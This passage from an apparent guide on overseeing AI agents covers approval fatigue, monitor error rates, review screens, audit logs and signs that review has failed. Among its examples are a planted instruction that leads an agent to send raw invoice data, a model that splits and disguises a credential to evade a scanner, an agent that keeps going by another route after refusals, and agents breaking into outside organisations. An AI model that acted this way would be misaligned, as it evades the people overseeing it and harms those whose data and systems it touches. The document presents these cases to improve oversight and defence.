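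| Every flag | 208 | 8 | 4% | 2.2 hours |
| Flags left after the second check | 17.2 | 7.2 | 42% | 11 minutes |
| Flags on irreversible actions | 13.1 | 3.2 | 24% | 8 minutes |
| Flags on irreversible actions left after the second check | 3.4 | 2.9 | 85% | 2 minutes |

Adding the second check is the better first step because it removes about 190 false alarms a day and less than one real one. The operator can then hold the three or four remaining irreversible actions for approval and have people review the other 14 or so afterwards. But if the two checks share a model, they may share blind spots, and the second could clear more of the real flags than the operator expects.

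### Why people approve too much

The 97% approval rate among Claude Code's users doesn't by itself show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if one in 1,000 were bad. Someone has to plant a bad request to find out whether people are paying attention.

In a study of 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

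This is the company's own account, published to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. But they did worse in longer sessions, which looks more like fatigue than an effect of lower stakes.

The counts also show that a tired reviewer adds little to a good classifier. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so adding their reviews would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

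Other research finds similar problems in everyday use. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the action had been approved automatically, and in 31, the request didn't show what the command would do. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. All the reports describe failures, so they can't show how often approval works. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval requests in production tools show only the command.

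A tool shouldn't treat repeated approvals as evidence that the user wants it to approve such actions automatically. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and delivery pressure. Refusals can also fail to stop an agent. One practitioner refused several requests, and the agent carried on by another route. After a refusal, the operator should therefore send the agent's next attempts at the same task to a person. Similarly, Anthropic's classifier stops the agent and calls the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

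### What a reviewer can see

Hossain and colleagues tested whether better screens help. In one of their scenarios, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A planted instruction gets the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file and then ask to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks harmless, so the request seems fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

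Each of four groups of 20 people used a different screen and made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action, including file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The same, with the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
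| The same facts, linked in a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the benefit of organising it is less certain. After adjustment, the last screen cut unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the full log, but plausible effects ranged from a 19.7-point cut to a 3.8-point rise. When the violation depended on several linked steps, people using either of these two screens approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests.

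Half the requests were unsafe, far more than in a real queue, so reviewers at work would probably be less suspicious than these volunteers. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. For refunds above the limit, the operator should at least show reviewers the courier's date, the date in the order record and the refund rule side by side.

People may also judge larger decisions more carefully than single steps. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Some of those rejections probably reflect disagreements about how to do the work rather than safety concerns. Still, an operator could have a person approve the plan for a batch of work and use software to check that each step stays within it.

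Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports on an Anthropic study in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often. This can work for a programmer watching one agent, but nobody can do the same for a refund system that handles thousands of claims.

### What automatic judges miss

If people review only what a monitor flags, they miss the problems it misses. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compared an automatic judge with human review on an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. The agent was in commercial use, but a test program generated the conversations. In one batch, people found nine recurring problems, and the automatic judge caught two. In another batch of 100 conversations, people confirmed 23 defects, and the judge caught none.

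The language model acting as judge had flagged many such problems. It recorded a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of these notes concerned the contents of the cart or the step where the customer confirms the order. But the judge could score only intent, personalisation and brand voice, and it put 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The check that could fail a conversation was based only on crashes, missing replies and a few fixed tests, not on these scores.

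The result is therefore weak evidence that models can't spot defects, but it is a good reason to trace what happens to a judge's findings and check whether they can stop anything. Some of the missed defects were also hard to see in a single message. For example, if a customer says she is allergic to dairy and then asks the agent to confirm an order that contains milk, the judge has to compare the cart with what she said earlier. The test program produced many such conversations, so the check might catch a larger share of the problems in ordinary orders.

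Operators also can't use the number of flags to work out how many bad actions there are, unless they know the monitor's error rates very precisely. Zhang and colleagues discuss a standard correction, which can be written as

share of bad actions = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

In the earlier example, the monitor flags 2.078% of actions, so the formula gives (2.078% − 2%) / (80% − 2%) = 0.1%, which is correct. But if the operator believed the false alarm rate was 2.078% instead of 2%, the formula would give zero. If a check never flags anything, the formula can't recover the number of bad actions.

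People therefore need to read a random sample of the actions that the monitor passed. In the example, about 9,800 actions a day pass, and 2 of them are bad. A reviewer who reads 200 a day would find a bad one about every 25 days. That is far too slow to prevent harm, but over several months the reviewer could notice that the monitor had become much worse.

### Judging whole sequences of actions

A monitor that looks at one action at a time can miss harm that builds up over several steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that a scanner had blocked from using a credential. The model split the credential into two pieces, disguised them, and rejoined them when the program ran, so the scanner never processed the whole credential.

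OpenAI says it paused internal use of the model and built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue. In a small set of replayed sessions, the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses low severity. The company gives no catch rate or false alarm rate. One miss was a command that would have tried to stop every process the model was allowed to stop, and it did no harm only because it timed out.

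Hossain and colleagues tested a different design, which records where each file came from. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could also block actions, the share of runs in which one agent carried out an unsafe action fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

In a multi-agent system, the sequence also has to span more than one agent. Anthropic points out that a worker agent receives the orchestrator's instruction as if it came from the user, so a task the user never wanted can look authorised. Anthropic's classifier therefore checks the task when the orchestrator hands it out and reviews the worker's actions before the result returns. If the second check finds a problem, the classifier adds a warning to the result, but the orchestrator still receives it. A refund system should probably hold the result instead, because a supervisor that ignores the warning could order a payment.

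### Tracing a bad outcome to one agent

When a wrong refund gets through, the reviewer needs to find out which part of the system to fix. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that this is hard when several agents each make part of a decision and keep separate logs, and it recommends a single audit log for all exchanges between agents. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out five questions that reviewers must be able to answer from the records.

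| Question | What the refund records should contain |
|---|---|
| What happened? | The database agent's query and the exact date it returned |
| In what context? | Earlier refusals, retries, approvals and handovers on the same claim |
| Did it break a rule? | Every fact the rule depends on, including the delivery date and the version of the rule |
| Who was responsible? | The chain from the customer's request through each agent to the payment |
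| Can the reviewer trust the record? | Protection against later changes, in a store that agents cannot edit |

One missing field can make a rule impossible to check, however long the log is. If the log lacks the delivery date, reviewers can't use it to tell whether a refund was late. Nian and colleagues say that current tools often leave out retries, approvals and handovers. Without these records, a refund that the supervisor refused twice before approving looks the same as one it approved immediately.

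Software can protect the record by giving each entry a digital fingerprint calculated partly from the entry before it, so that changing one entry leaves fingerprints that no longer match. Signatures also let an outsider check who wrote each entry. In tests by Nian and colleagues, checking actions before they ran and keeping tamper-evident records added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, which is short enough for most systems. The entries can still be false, however. If the database agent signs a false date, the signature proves only that the agent reported it.

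With good records, software can sometimes identify the agent at fault very accurately. Laws and colleagues built a system in which agents produce a verified trace of every action. An auditor checks the cryptographic evidence, and a language model looks for attacks that follow the rules of the protocol. The system detected 98% of attacks and identified the right agent. Some of the attackers got an honest agent to give the wrong answer for them, so blaming whichever agent gave the final answer would not have worked.

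That figure applies to attacks that the researchers planted, using agents that didn't cooperate with each other. An operator with ordinary, unsigned logs shouldn't expect the same accuracy, especially for accidental errors.

Human reviewers can also blame the wrong agent. In the failed runs where a content filter had stopped the orchestrator, human annotators mostly blamed other agents. Faults are also hard for people to find. When Zhang and colleagues had two people independently read the same 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with only 8 in common.

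A reviewer can test a suspicion by rerunning the claim in a test copy with one message corrected, more than once because agents can answer the same input differently. If the supervisor refuses the headphones refund once it receives the true date, the false date caused the approval. The reviewer then compares the database agent's report with the order record to see which was wrong. Sometimes no single agent is at fault, as when exchanging the headphones restarted the refund period and every agent followed its instructions.

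### Signs that review has failed

It is a warning sign if reviewers approve nearly every proposal, decide within seconds and never edit anything. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. It also recommends planting harmless but wrong proposals and using software to block any that reviewers approve. If reviewers reject only 3 of 20 planted refunds, the operator should assume that review stops roughly 15% of bad refunds and set the system's other limits accordingly.

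If 208 flags arrive each day and the staff can properly check 180, the queue grows by 28 a day. After 30 days it holds 840 items, nearly five days' work, and many of the flagged payments may have become impossible to reverse. Reviewers can also clear the queue by reading each item less carefully, so the operator should track how long each decision takes as well as the queue's length. The operator can fix the backlog by cutting false alarms, adding staff or slowing the agents down.

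The most serious sign of poor review is that outsiders find incidents first, as Hugging Face did with the break-in by OpenAI's agents. For a refund system, the first report might come from a customer, a bank or an accountant. A lack of complaints isn't good evidence that review works, though, since two of the organisations that Claude broke into hadn't noticed. For each incident, the operator should note who found it and how long that took, then check which level of review the action had received and whether a reviewer could have recognised the problem from the record.
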